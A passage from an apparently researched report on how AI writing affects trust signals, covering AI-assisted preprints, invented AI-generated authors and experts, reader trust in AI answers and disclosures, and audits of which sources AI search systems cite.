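Scientists have also used writing as a rough guide to quality. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. To identify AI-assisted papers, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then searched newer abstracts for vocabulary typical of the rewrites. They measured writing complexity by sentence and word length, and took publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a sign of quality.

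Among papers without signs of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published. Among AI-assisted papers, which were more complex on average, those with more complex writing were less likely to be published. The same reversal appeared with other measures, such as the amount of promotional language. The researchers also found it in 7,243 submissions to a large machine learning conference, where they could use reviewers' scores instead of publication. So an impressive style, which used to be a mildly good sign in a paper, is now a good or bad sign depending on whether AI helped write it, which the reader usually doesn't know.

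The study can't establish why this happened. The detection method misses authors who heavily edit the AI's text, as Kusumegi and colleagues point out, so the AI-assisted group may contain a disproportionate number of careless users. Reviewers may also mark down papers that sound like a chatbot, even when the research is good. The data end in mid-2024, so they provide little evidence about today's models, which write much better than GPT-3.5 did.

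### Invented experts and authors

Some professional editors have published articles by people who don't exist. In August 2025 Wired and Business Insider removed features by a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard, as Tobitt (2025) reported in *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles*. The Wired article was about couples who got married in online meeting spaces, and the people in it did not match anyone real. According to TheWrap's *Publications Including Wired, Business Insider Take Down Apparently Fake Articles*, at least six publications had run pieces under Blanchard's name. One was the free speech magazine Index on Censorship, which has admitted publishing an AI-written article by Blanchard about journalism in Guatemala.

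The Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news site, described a similar case in *We unknowingly published an AI column by a fake author*. Its opinion editor, Kevin Edwards, saw nothing unusual in a column the site ran on 7 April 2026, but he became suspicious when the author sent an invoice under a different name. Edwards then found that the author's social media links were dead and the portrait was AI-generated. He went back over other recent submissions from new authors and found a batch of AI-written columns under invented names.

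Tobitt (2026) reports in *AI in journalism* that Wired caught Blanchard in the same way. This fits signalling theory quite well. Writing a good column under a false name takes almost no effort, but getting paid under that name is difficult, and both attempts failed at that stage.

Waugh (2026) reported in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* that more than 30 articles in outlets including Forbes, Vice, Glamour and Tom's Guide had quoted Dr Eleni Nicolaou, supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus. Waugh could find no trace of her practice, and all her online profiles led back to a company that sells paint-by-numbers kits and described her as its expert in residence. Qwoted, a service that puts journalists in touch with experts, removed her after finding that her details were false. By then, a journalist who looked her up would have found dozens of quotations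 in well-known outlets, each of which made it seem safer to quote her again.

These cases were discovered because somebody made a mistake or started checking, so we can't use them to estimate how common invented authors are. They do show that AI text can get past professional editors. Paul Linford, who edits a news site for British journalists, told Index on Censorship that an earlier fake newspaper had been easy to recognise because the writing was so bad. He doubts that bad writing will help people recognise fakes for much longer.

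### People who know their subject but write badly

Judging sources by polish was unfair to some careful ones even before AI. In the worked example, one careful source in ten wrote unpolished pages, perhaps because English was their second language, and a reader gave each of them a 12.5 percent chance of being careful. With AI, half as many careful sources in the example write unpolished pages.

There is good evidence that scientists whose first language isn't English benefit. Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists posted more preprints after they started using language models. Depending on the archive, the increase was between 43 and 89 percent for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and between 24 and 46 percent for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Names are a crude guide to first language, but the gap is in the expected direction.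 Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, found a sharp rise in complex vocabulary in 2024 across 21 million scientific abstracts. The rise was largest among authors working in non-native English contexts, especially those whose language is very different from English. They think AI may let more people take part in science while making papers harder for the public to read.

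On Freelancer.com, too, the writing tool improved the letters of weaker writers most. This is fairer to good programmers who write poor English, but it also made letters less informative, because the tool improves bad programmers' letters as well.

Losing a signal can leave every worker better off. If half the workers in Spence's example are less able and y* is 1.5, a less able worker gets 1 and a more able worker keeps 1.25 after paying for education. Without the signal, employers would pay each of them the average, 1.5. Those employers lose nothing when they can't tell workers apart, because they pay what the average worker is worth, but a homeowner who believes the wrong forecast ends up with the wrong heating system.

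Readers can also still check a page's content. Suppose the references support the savings figure on 90 percent of careful pages and 30 percent of careless ones. Finding that they support it then multiplies the odds that the page is careful by 3, as polish used to. But the reader now has to do work that the writer used to do, and most readers won't, while even false references can raise trust. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers could do some of the checking, such as verifying claims and flagging inconsistent methods, but they didn't test this.

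### Why newcomers lose most

Spence remarked that signals matter most for people who are seldom in the market. For them, signals take the place of the reputation for honest reporting that frequent participants can build. So polish was most useful to unknown sources, who had little other evidence to offer.

Suppose that in the worked example, 60 percent of careful sources and 20 percent of careless ones have a familiar name, and that within each group, sources with familiar names are no more polished than the rest. A familiar name then multiplies the odds that a source is careful by 3, and an unknown name halves them.

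| Polished page from | Chance that the source is careful, before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| a familiar name | 90% | 76% |
| an unknown name | 60% | 35% |

A reader who believes a source whenever it is more likely to be careful than not once believed polished pages by unknown authors, but now believes none of them. Yet such pages make up 38 of every 100 careful sources. Names now decide more cases in this example, even though they haven't become better evidence, because an author can no longer make up for being unknown by writing well.

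The shift towards reputation was larger on Freelancer.com. Each extra point of reputation score raised a worker's odds by more in 2024 than before ChatGPT. The growing number of applications may be part of the reason. The average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Employers seriously considered about 12 of the 29 and 17 of the 63, and the site lists applicants with better reputations higher up.

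Reputation was a poor replacement for written proposals. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other visible facts about a worker explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability that proposals had revealed. A good programmer with no past jobs on the site is therefore hard to distinguish from a bad one, and can't build a history until somebody hires them. Cui and colleagues also warn that the shift may favour established workers, though they found no change in overall hiring or wages in the first few months.

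Editors are making similar adjustments. Edwards regrets that he now has to treat new writers with suspicion, and the Mississippi Free Press plans to recruit more of its freelancers through local networks. Local recruiting is a sensible defence against invented authors, but it puts real writers without local contacts at a disadvantage. In science, Kusumegi and colleagues expect that reviewers who can no longer judge by the writing may rely more on an author's pedigree and university, which would reduce the benefit to researchers outside the rich English-speaking countries.

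But they also found that after Microsoft added an AI chat to Bing in February 2023, people who came to a large preprint archive from Bing began opening newer and less-cited papers, relative to people who came from Google. Scientists who had started using language models also cited work with slightly fewer citations than other scientists did. So readers who use AI to look for papers may come across unknown authors more often, even as editors and employers become warier of them.

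## What makes people trust an AI answer or an AI-assisted source?

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and roughly one in four use them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults. The AI answers in search engines reach more people. Sixty percent of adults read them, as do 72 percent of adults under 30, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026). Fewer people get news from AI. In Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), the researcher Amy Ross Arguedas says 10 percent of people around the world had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7 percent a year earlier. Only 1 percent call AI their main source of news.

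Few readers open the pages that an AI answer cites. TheWrap's *Google's AI Summaries Have Chopped Article Clicks Down by Half* describes data Pew published in 2025 on the Google use of 900 American adults. According to Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*, people clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary.

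The gap between 8 and 15 percent probably overstates how much AI summaries reduce clicks, because summaries rarely appear on searches for a particular website, which usually require a click anyway. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran 11,372 real queries through Google in late 2024 and found AI answers for 49 percent of questions but only 4 percent of searches for a particular website.

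People say they check more often than this. In Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which covers six countries, a third of people said they consistently click through to the sources of AI search answers, and 28 percent said they rarely or never do. If a third of users opened a source just one time in ten, they alone would click in about 3 percent of visits, three times the share Pew recorded. The two studies cover different people, and Arguedas warns that survey respondents may misremember or give the answer that sounds good.

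In the 2026 survey, 4 percent of all respondents said they always or often click through from chatbots to news sources, compared with 19 percent from search engines and 17 percent from social media. Most respondents don't use chatbots for news, but among those who do, roughly four in ten say they always or often click through. These users are also more likely to trust the answers. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 44 percent of active users trust AI-generated news, while Press Gazette reports that a fifth of all respondents trust chatbot answers.

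### Links, ratings and marked doubts

If readers rarely leave the page, what they see on it matters a lot. Sinan Aral and Haiwen Li tested this in spring 2024 with 4,927 people, recruited online to match the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each person saw answers to the same nine queries, including "how often do adults need vaccines" and one about whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. The text came from Google's AI answers and was the same for everyone.

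Li and Aral showed one group the text as an AI answer without references. They showed another group the text formatted as an ordinary Google result and told them that AI had not written it. Four more groups saw the AI answer with something added. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a seven-point scale, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings into a trust score after reversing the bias rating. Participants also rated how willing they would be to share each answer with a friend.

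| What people saw | Compared with | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search result | Plain AI answer | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| AI answer with references | Plain AI answer | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| One reference broken or irrelevant | All references valid | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| "Helpful" to 5–35% of users | "Helpful" to 65–95% | −0.21 | −0.29 |
| Coloured highlighting of certainty | Plain AI answer | −0.16 | −0.18 |
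| Only doubtful claims highlighted | Doubtful and well-supported claims highlighted | −0.34 | −0.49 |
| Explanation of how AI search works | Plain AI answer | −0.01 | +0.01 |

The effects are small. An increase of 0.09 is equivalent to nine people in a hundred raising their score by one point while the rest kept theirs the same. The effect of the AI label on trust is even smaller and could be due to chance (p = 0.27 in the stricter of two tests). However, people were clearly less willing to share an answer they believed came from AI.

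References made people trust an answer more, and one bad reference didn't noticeably reduce that trust. In the seven answers compared, the bad link was broken in five and led to an irrelevant page in two. Li and Aral left out two more answers because Google's own versions contained errors. For example, the one about fighting inflation included measures against deflation. People who saw references spent about six seconds longer on each page and made roughly one extra click for every three pages, but the researchers found no sign that they noticed the bad links. The other references in each answer were valid, so the experiment doesn't show that an answer with only invented references would be trusted as much.

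The displayed percentage of users who found an answer helpful was a random number, but it changed trust more than references did. On average, showing a percentage made almost no difference (+0.02). Assuming high and low percentages appeared about equally often, a high one raised trust by about 0.12 and a low one reduced it by about 0.09. A company that displayed only high percentages would therefore gain a little trust whatever the quality of its answers.

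Li and Aral highlighted claims in orange if they had conflicting evidence online and in green if they had valid references. By the same arithmetic, answers with only orange seem to have lost about 0.33 points and answers with both colours almost nothing, which seems inconsistent with the paper's conclusion that highlighting reduces trust in both versions. Lower trust may have been the right response to the orange, since those claims were disputed. But participants rated whole answers, so we can't tell whether they doubted the right sentences. Either way, a search company that wants its answers to be trusted has a reason to add links and leave out warnings about conflicting evidence.

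References raised trust more among people without a college degree and among those who had never worked in technology. At the time, about a third of the participants had never used an AI search engine, and the questions were not their own. People might read more carefully when they need the answer for a decision, such as whether to buy a heat pump.

### Learning which adviser to believe

Someone who uses the same assistant every day could judge it by how often it turns out to be right. Jones, Wong and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people do this (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 2026).

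Participants first answered 30 questions with two options each, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One asks when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-10 size. (The answer is day 9, but many people say day 5.) Students got about half of the 30 right, no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong.

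In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers measured how many people switched to its answer. In some groups, the website showed the correct answer after each conversation, so people could see how good the advice had been.

| Experiment | Fifth question | Correct answers shown? | Switched: adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
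|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | One they had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | One they had confidently got right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much more on the adviser that had been right. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference (38 versus 48 percent, p = 0.35). In the third experiment, people were on average 95 percent sure of their answer to the fifth question, and they were right. Almost half still gave it up on the adviser's advice, even though the adviser had been wrong four times in a row.

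Feedback did not fully protect people either. In the first experiment, students who had watched the adviser fail four times rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but 61 percent of them still followed it on a question they were unsure about. Jones and colleagues estimated that 40 percent of participants would have switched on those questions by chance. A good record can also mislead people when the adviser makes a mistake. The 67 percent in the third experiment gave up a correct answer for a wrong one from an adviser that had always been right before.

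Jones and colleagues had expected people to notice bad advice without being shown the answers, and to some extent people did. During the first four rounds of the third experiment, in conversations without feedback, the adviser persuaded 81 percent of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth, but only 48 percent when it argued for a falsehood. But people who rejected its false claims didn't go on to distrust the adviser, and on the fifth question they were as easy to persuade as anyone else.

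Why is it so hard to judge an adviser without seeing the answers? The obvious method is to check how often it agrees with you. Suppose you are right with probability q on two-option questions and the adviser is right with probability a, independently of you. You agree when you are both right or both wrong, which happens with probability

aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

If you are right 80 percent of the time, a perfect adviser agrees with you on 80 percent of questions and one that guesses agrees on 50 percent, so you can eventually tell them apart. But if you are right only half the time (q = 0.5), the formula gives 0.5 for every value of the adviser's accuracy, a, and agreement doesn't help you judge the adviser. Jones and colleagues created this situation in their experiment by choosing questions so that people were right on half of the first four and the adviser agreed with them on half. In everyday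 life, people can judge advice on subjects they know well, but they mostly ask about things they don't know. An adviser that shares their mistakes will also seem more accurate than one that corrects them.

Participants could not rely on the quality of the arguments either. Across all four experiments, someone who was 90 percent sure of their answer was about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true argument from the AI than a false one. For someone who was 50 percent sure, the difference was about one point.

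So people can use a track record when they see outcomes soon and clearly, but for many questions they don't. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice may come late and depend on many other things, while historical and political questions may never be settled. The heat pump example is somewhere in between. Homeowners see their bills, but these also depend on the weather and the price of electricity, and most homeowners will buy only one heat pump in 15 years, so they have a single outcome to learn from.

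### Human advisers

The fourth experiment compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers. The researchers recruited 386 American adults online and had some of them play the adviser. They assigned both the human and AI advisers an answer to argue for. Everybody being advised saw the correct answers, and no adviser was always wrong. The researchers didn't tell people whether their adviser was a person or a machine, but 94 percent of those who talked to the AI guessed correctly.

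Over all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83 percent of the time and the human adviser's 65 percent of the time, including conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. In the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, the AI persuaded 83 percent of the people it disagreed with and human advisers persuaded 50 percent. Trust in the AI started high, and Jones and colleagues found little evidence that a run of good advice raised it further. Bad advice mostly lowered it.

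A good record mattered more for the AI than for human advisers. On the fifth question, 90 percent of people switched to the AI's answer if it had always been right, and 55 percent if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51 and 45 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. One possible reason is that the human advisers often gave bad reasons for correct answers. They made false statements in 35 percent of the conversations in which they argued for the correct answer, compared with 5 percent for the AI. A false claim, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile high, can make an adviser seem less expert even when the answer is right.

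These advisers were other participants with no special knowledge, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether people would trust a chatbot over a heating engineer. The other results are limited too, because the first three experiments used students at one American university, and the fourth, with a broader group, had no condition without feedback. Nobody earned anything for a correct answer, and everyone had five short conversations in one sitting. The models were also told to defend falsehoods as persuasively as they could. Real assistants are right far more often, and their mistakes are usually accidental, so 48 percent is not an estimate of how often people believe a chatbot's errors. I expect the need for feedback to apply to real assistants more than the percentages do.

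### Admitting to the use of AI

A chatbot is obviously AI, but a person or news site that uses AI can choose whether to say so. *The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, reports that disclosing AI use reduced trust in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18 percent less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less (Ober, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, 2025). Saying that AI had only done the proofreading, or that a person had reviewed its work, did not prevent the loss. Trust fell furthest when somebody else revealed the AI use.

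The trust penalty for disclosing AI use seems to fall mostly on the person. In a follow-up study, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure made someone's way of working seem less normal, and the person less committed and less authentic. Polished writing is no longer good evidence of effort, so an admission of AI use may be one of the few clues to effort that readers have left. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an experiment by Rae in which people rated a text's quality about the same whether or not its label mentioned AI, but thought the writer less qualified and less hard-working if it did. Similarly, according to *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an earlier experiment found that readers trusted news articles labelled as AI-generated less, even though they judged them accurate and fair, and that listing the articles' sources reduced the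 effect.

The experiment in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* found that not every disclosure of AI use lowers trust, and about two-thirds of its participants preferred detailed disclosures. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study of research abstracts by Akpinar and colleagues. Readers speculated about who or what had written the text unless there was a disclosure, which stopped the speculation and made them find the text more trustworthy. They rated abstracts written by a person and edited by AI as the clearest, and those written entirely by AI lowest for quality and trust. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) notes that disclosure in advertising has had both positive and negative effects. The disclosure experiments it reviews all used American, Dutch or British participants.

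Readers' prior expectations can't fully explain how an AI label affects trust. The findings in *Expectations and Practices* fit the idea that a label hurts when readers assumed that a person did the work, and helps when they already suspected AI. But *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) notes that in Schilke and Reimann's experiments, trust fell whether or not participants already suspected AI use. It also describes research in which the penalty appeared only where people believed that some of the texts came from AI and others didn't. Much of the web is now like this, and Amazon buyers already accuse unlabeled books of being AI-generated.

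### Why sources hide it

A penalty for honesty gives sources a reason to keep quiet. Suppose that disclosure costs a source d in trust, exposure by somebody else costs a larger amount e, and the chance of exposure is p. Hiding then costs less on average when

p < d / e

If disclosing AI use lowers trust by 20 percent, as it did for the graphic designers, and being exposed lowers it by 40 percent (an invented figure), hiding AI use preserves more trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. For most web pages, that chance is probably far lower. Schilke and Reimann suggest in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025) that strictly enforced rules, backed by AI detectors, could persuade people to disclose. But detectors tend to miss text that an author has edited heavily, and invoices exposed the invented columnists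 described earlier.

The penalty can also fall on the wrong sources. Suppose there are 100 AI-assisted sources and 100 others, and half of each group are careful. If 60 percent of the careful AI-assisted sources disclose their use of AI and 20 percent of the careless ones do, 30 careful and 10 careless sources carry a label. Then 75 percent of labelled sources are careful, compared with 44 percent of unlabelled ones (70 out of 160), so readers ought to trust labelled sources more. If readers trust them less, careful sources have a reason to stop disclosing. Once only 20 percent of the careful AI-assisted sources disclose, labelled and unlabelled sources are equally likely to be careful.

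These proportions are invented, and nobody seems to have measured whether careful sources really disclose more. People also have other reasons not to disclose. In a survey of 777 researchers cited in *Expectations and Practices*, the possible reasons included having decided for oneself that the use was appropriate and feeling that using AI had become normal. If readers also come to see AI use as normal, the penalty may fade, though Schilke and Reimann say it is too early to know.

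According to Arguedas, about a third of people who use chatbots for news have used them to evaluate news sources, for example by asking how reliable one is. This use ranks higher in places such as Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom or trust in the news tends to be low.

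## Which sources do AI search systems cite, and can a source engineer its way in?

Few readers open the pages that an AI answer cites, so what they learn depends largely on which pages the system chooses. Researchers ask AI search systems thousands of questions and count how often they cite each website. Their results seem to conflict. In some audits, a few outlets get a large share of the citations, while in others, AI systems cite less popular and more varied sites than ordinary search engines do.

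### Concentrated or varied?

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 24,069 conversations from spring 2025 in which people asked 12 AI search models their own questions. The answers contained 366,087 citations, 9 percent of them to news outlets. For OpenAI's models, 67 percent of news citations went to the top 20 outlets, including 23 percent to Reuters and 12 percent to the Associated Press.

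For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) had a program type 712 questions about politics, health and the environment into the public versions of four AI search systems. The answers cited 7,675 websites. The 25 most-cited sites, led by Wikipedia, received 24 percent of the citations, while 59 percent of the websites were cited only once.

However, Kirsten and colleagues compared five AI systems with Google's ordinary results and found that 89 percent of the sites in Google's results were among the million most visited on the web, against 81 to 86 percent for the AI systems. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, 2025) ran 55,936 queries, mostly based on trending topics, through six AI systems, Google and Bing. Of all the websites that came up, 37 percent appeared only in the AI answers.

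| Audit | AI systems | Queries | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | 12 models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google | 24,069 conversations | Gini coefficient of news citations | 0.83 (OpenAI), 0.77 (Perplexity), 0.69 (Google) |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | 712 | Gini coefficient of all citations | 0.68 |
| Kirsten and colleagues | Five from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity | 4,706 | Share of sites in the top million by visits | 81–86%, against 89% for ordinary search |
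| Zhang and colleagues | ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Mode, Copilot, Grok, Perplexity | 55,936 | Gini coefficient of all citations | Lower than for Google and Bing |

Both findings can be true, because concentration, popularity and variety are different things. Suppose a system cites ten sites ten times each, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0. If it then also cites 40 new sites once each, the coefficient rises to 0.51, even though the system now cites five times as many sites and the original ten's share of citations has fallen from 100 to 71 percent. Yang's data has a similar pattern. Perplexity's models had a higher Gini coefficient than Google's, but their top 20 outlets received a smaller share of the news citations (28.5 percent against 31.9). Perplexity cited 1,430 different outlets and Google 881, and many of Perplexity's extra outlets appeared only once or twice.

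Yang did not compare AI systems with ordinary search, where earlier audits had also found news citations concentrated. Zhang and colleagues did, and found all six AI systems somewhat less concentrated, though only Gemini and Grok differed from both Google and Bing by a statistically significant margin. So AI search can be quite concentrated and still be a little less so than ordinary search.

A system could send all its citations to a single site without that site being popular, so popularity has to be measured separately. Zhang and colleagues ranked sites by number of visitors, with 1 as the most visited. The median site ranked 746th in Google's results and 2,412th in Bing's. The median was 713th for ChatGPT, 1,362nd for Perplexity, and close to 4,000th for Gemini and Copilot. Every AI system except ChatGPT tended to cite less popular sites than Google did, while three of the six tended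 to cite more popular sites than Bing did.

ChatGPT's citations differ from those of other search systems in several of these audits. In Kirsten and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o with an optional search tool cited fewer sites from the top million than Google did, but the ones it cited ranked higher, with a median rank of 1,124 compared with 2,352 for Google. Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT cited Reuters and the Associated Press more often than Google or Bing did, which fits Yang's figures for OpenAI.

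AI search systems cite a wide variety of sites across thousands of answers, but any one reader sees little of that variety. In Zhang and colleagues' audit, the AI systems cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while ordinary search engines listed 10.3. Drawing on unfamiliar sites didn't add much content either. Kirsten and colleagues found that AI answers covered about as many topics as Google's first page.

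AI search and ordinary search use mostly different pages, even within one company. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 11,500 queries to Google's ordinary search, its AI Overviews and Gemini in December 2025. On average, only 18 percent of the pages that appeared in either the AI Overview or the ordinary results appeared in both. For the AI Overview and Gemini, the figure was 11 percent.

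It is less clear whether the pages AI search cites are better than ordinary results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, found that nearly 30 percent of the websites cited in AI Overviews were missing from the first page of ordinary results, and that the cited sites were more credible than the ordinary results shown with them. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews and Gemini were less likely than ordinary search to use government and university sites, and that they relied on less credible sources for sensitive subjects such as politics. The two teams used different questions, so both may be right.

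Results also vary with the country, the company and how websites are counted. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), Baidu's AI overviews in Chinese showed fewer websites than Google's and concentrated much more on a few of them. Żatuchin (2026), in *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, counted 131,514 citations in answers about 66 brands and found that 18 percent of the websites accounted for 80 percent of the citations. The figure was 21 percent when he counted subdomains, such as the Finnish and Danish Wikipedias, as separate sites. Wikipedia was the most-cited site in 11 of the 12 languages.

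Audits also go out of date quickly. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after two months, AI Overviews shared only 18 percent of their pages with the first run, compared with 45 percent for ordinary search. They also asked yes-or-no questions twice, five minutes apart, and between 9 and 27 percent of the answers changed, depending on the system. For example, Google's AI changed its answer from no to yes on whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre.

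Ordinary search results often disagree too. All ten agreed on only 16 percent of these questions. A reader with ten pages about heat pumps can at least see that the estimates differ, whereas an AI answer may give one figure today and another tomorrow.

### What goes with being cited

Publishers want to know why an AI search system cites one page rather than another, and an industry now advises them. It usually recommends adding a list of frequently asked questions, a summary box, an author biography and hidden labels that describe the page to machines. Two large studies from 2026 tested this advice, and both found that it has very little effect.

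Moore and Dunne (2026), in *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews about business software. They collected about two million citations over six months and examined 10,000 of the cited pages. Both work for Discovered Labs, which sells AI-visibility services. Chen and Koudas, whose tests of OpenAI's search tool were described earlier, also sent their questions about home internet to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity every day for 90 days, and added a smaller set about software for architects and builders.

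In both studies, pages with the recommended features got more citations overall, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers compared pages within the same website. In Chen and Koudas's data, pages with a question block had 18 percent more citations than other pages overall, but 3 percent fewer within a website, a difference that could be due to chance. The overall comparison is misleading because well-known sites use these blocks more often and get more citations anyway.

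Suppose a famous site has 100 pages with ten citations each, and an obscure one has 100 pages with two each. Forty of the famous site's pages have a question block, and 20 of the obscure site's do. The 60 pages with a block then average 7.3 citations, and the other 140 average 5.4. In this example of Simpson's paradox, the block seems to raise citations by 35 percent, although it makes no difference on either site.

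Writing about what people ask did help in both studies. Chen and Koudas compared pages on the same website and found that a page whose title matched the questions one standard deviation better had 14 percent more citations. A page whose best-matching paragraph was one standard deviation closer to the questions had 15.5 percent more. Moore and Dunne measured how many words a page shared with the questions and found a gain of about 30 percent per standard deviation.

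The studies disagree about how much the website itself matters. Moore and Dunne conclude that most of the variation in citations lies between websites, while in Chen and Koudas's data, 13 percent lies between websites and 87 percent between pages of the same site. I find Chen and Koudas's result more convincing because they tested how well the website predicted citations to pages they had held back, and it explained 4 percent of the variation. Moore and Dunne describe their own comparison of website and page features as an upper bound on what the website contributes.

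Chen and Koudas found that how often ChatGPT's own search had returned a page, and how high the page had ranked, explained 32 percent of the differences in ChatGPT's citations between pages of the same site. All the page features together explained 2.8 percent. Some link was inevitable, because a system can only cite pages it has found, but the result shows that most of the sorting happens before the model writes anything.

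This doesn't show a publisher how to rank well, though. The order depended only weakly on how well a page matched the search queries, and Chen and Koudas think it reflects signals they can't observe. The order also differs from Google's, since 97 percent of the pages that ChatGPT found were missing from Google's top 50. ChatGPT also writes new search queries every time, and two runs of the same question on the same day had only 15 percent of their cited pages in common.

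Some of those signals may be forms of popularity. Chen and Koudas found that pages linked from more websites were cited more, by 23 percent per standard deviation. The figure was 34 percent for Gemini and 4 percent for ChatGPT. They counted the links after collecting the citations, so some pages may have gained links because AI systems cited them. In that case, links and citations could each increase the other, as in Price's urn.

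Little-known sources depend more on what others write about them. Without search, ChatGPT's model named the small software vendors for at most 16 percent of the questions, against 61 to 72 percent for the large internet providers. When an answer cited a third-party page that named one of the software vendors, the odds that ChatGPT also named that vendor were 40 times higher, compared with four times higher for internet providers. A good page of its own may not be enough to get an unknown company into an answer.

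### Pages that a system reads but doesn't credit

ChatGPT reads far more pages than it cites, as the test described earlier showed, and it cites some kinds of page more readily than others. Chen and Koudas compared pages that ChatGPT's search had ranked equally. Reddit threads and comparison pages each had about 0.3 times the odds of being cited that other pages had, while brands' own pages had 1.7 times the odds. When someone asks about heat pumps, the system might read homeowners' complaints on Reddit and a comparison of ten models, then cite only the manufacturer. The answer may well reflect the complaints, but the reader won't see where they came from.

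We can't tell how much the uncredited pages shaped the answer. A listed page may have contributed nothing, and a company can leave pages off the list it discloses. OpenAI's system returned the pages its searches had found, so Chen and Koudas could count them. Google's system returned only the pages Gemini had used, so outsiders can't measure the gap between pages found and pages credited in the same way.

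Grossman and colleagues found that websites that block Google's AI crawler, the program that collects pages for its AI, were less likely to appear in AI Overviews, even though the Overviews could still use their content. Publishers who block the crawler may therefore lose credit without keeping their content out of AI answers.

Xu and colleagues split AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11 percent of them. Answers that cited more credible sites were hardly any better supported. Citing a respected source is therefore weak evidence that an answer matches what the source says.

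### Cited pages that AI wrote

Some of the cited pages are AI-generated. Allaham and Diakopoulos were able to extract the text of 19,154 pages cited in their audit (73 percent) and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram classified about 16 percent of these pages as AI-generated, and all four AI systems cited such pages.

The true share is probably higher. Pangram wrongly flagged none of 200 human-written texts in a trial, but it missed 31 percent of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it also missed 31 percent of the AI-written pages in the audit, the true share would be about 23 percent. This estimate is rough because the researchers couldn't confirm that AI had written all 105 articles, and a second detector disagreed with Pangram on 19 of them.

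The 25 most-cited websites supplied just 3 percent of the AI-written pages, and the rest came from thousands of sites with few citations each. So the long list of rarely cited sites that makes AI search look varied also brings in most of the AI-written text. A system could avoid most of that text by citing only famous sites, but it would then also shut out the unknown engineer who measures heat pumps.

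AI-written pages may be cited simply because they are common on the web, so this doesn't show that AI systems prefer them. Testing for a preference requires comparing pages that had the same chance of being cited. Kakimov and colleagues did this for Google's AI Overviews on questions about topics such as health and money, according to the summary in *User First Intelligence* (2026). Among pages at the same search rank, the Overviews cited AI-generated ones more often than human-written ones. These findings don't measure how accurate the pages are. The 16 percent may include both an engineer's careful AI-drafted article and pages from a site that publishes 500 unchecked articles a day.

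### Rewriting pages to win citations

Generative engine optimisation is the attempt to make a page more visible in AI answers. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *GEO*. They had a language model write answers from a set of web pages and tested nine ways of rewriting one of the pages. Adding statistics or quotations made a page noticeably more prominent in the answers, but repeating keywords, an old trick for ordinary search engines, did not. They found a similar pattern in a smaller test with 200 questions on Perplexity, a commercial AI search system.

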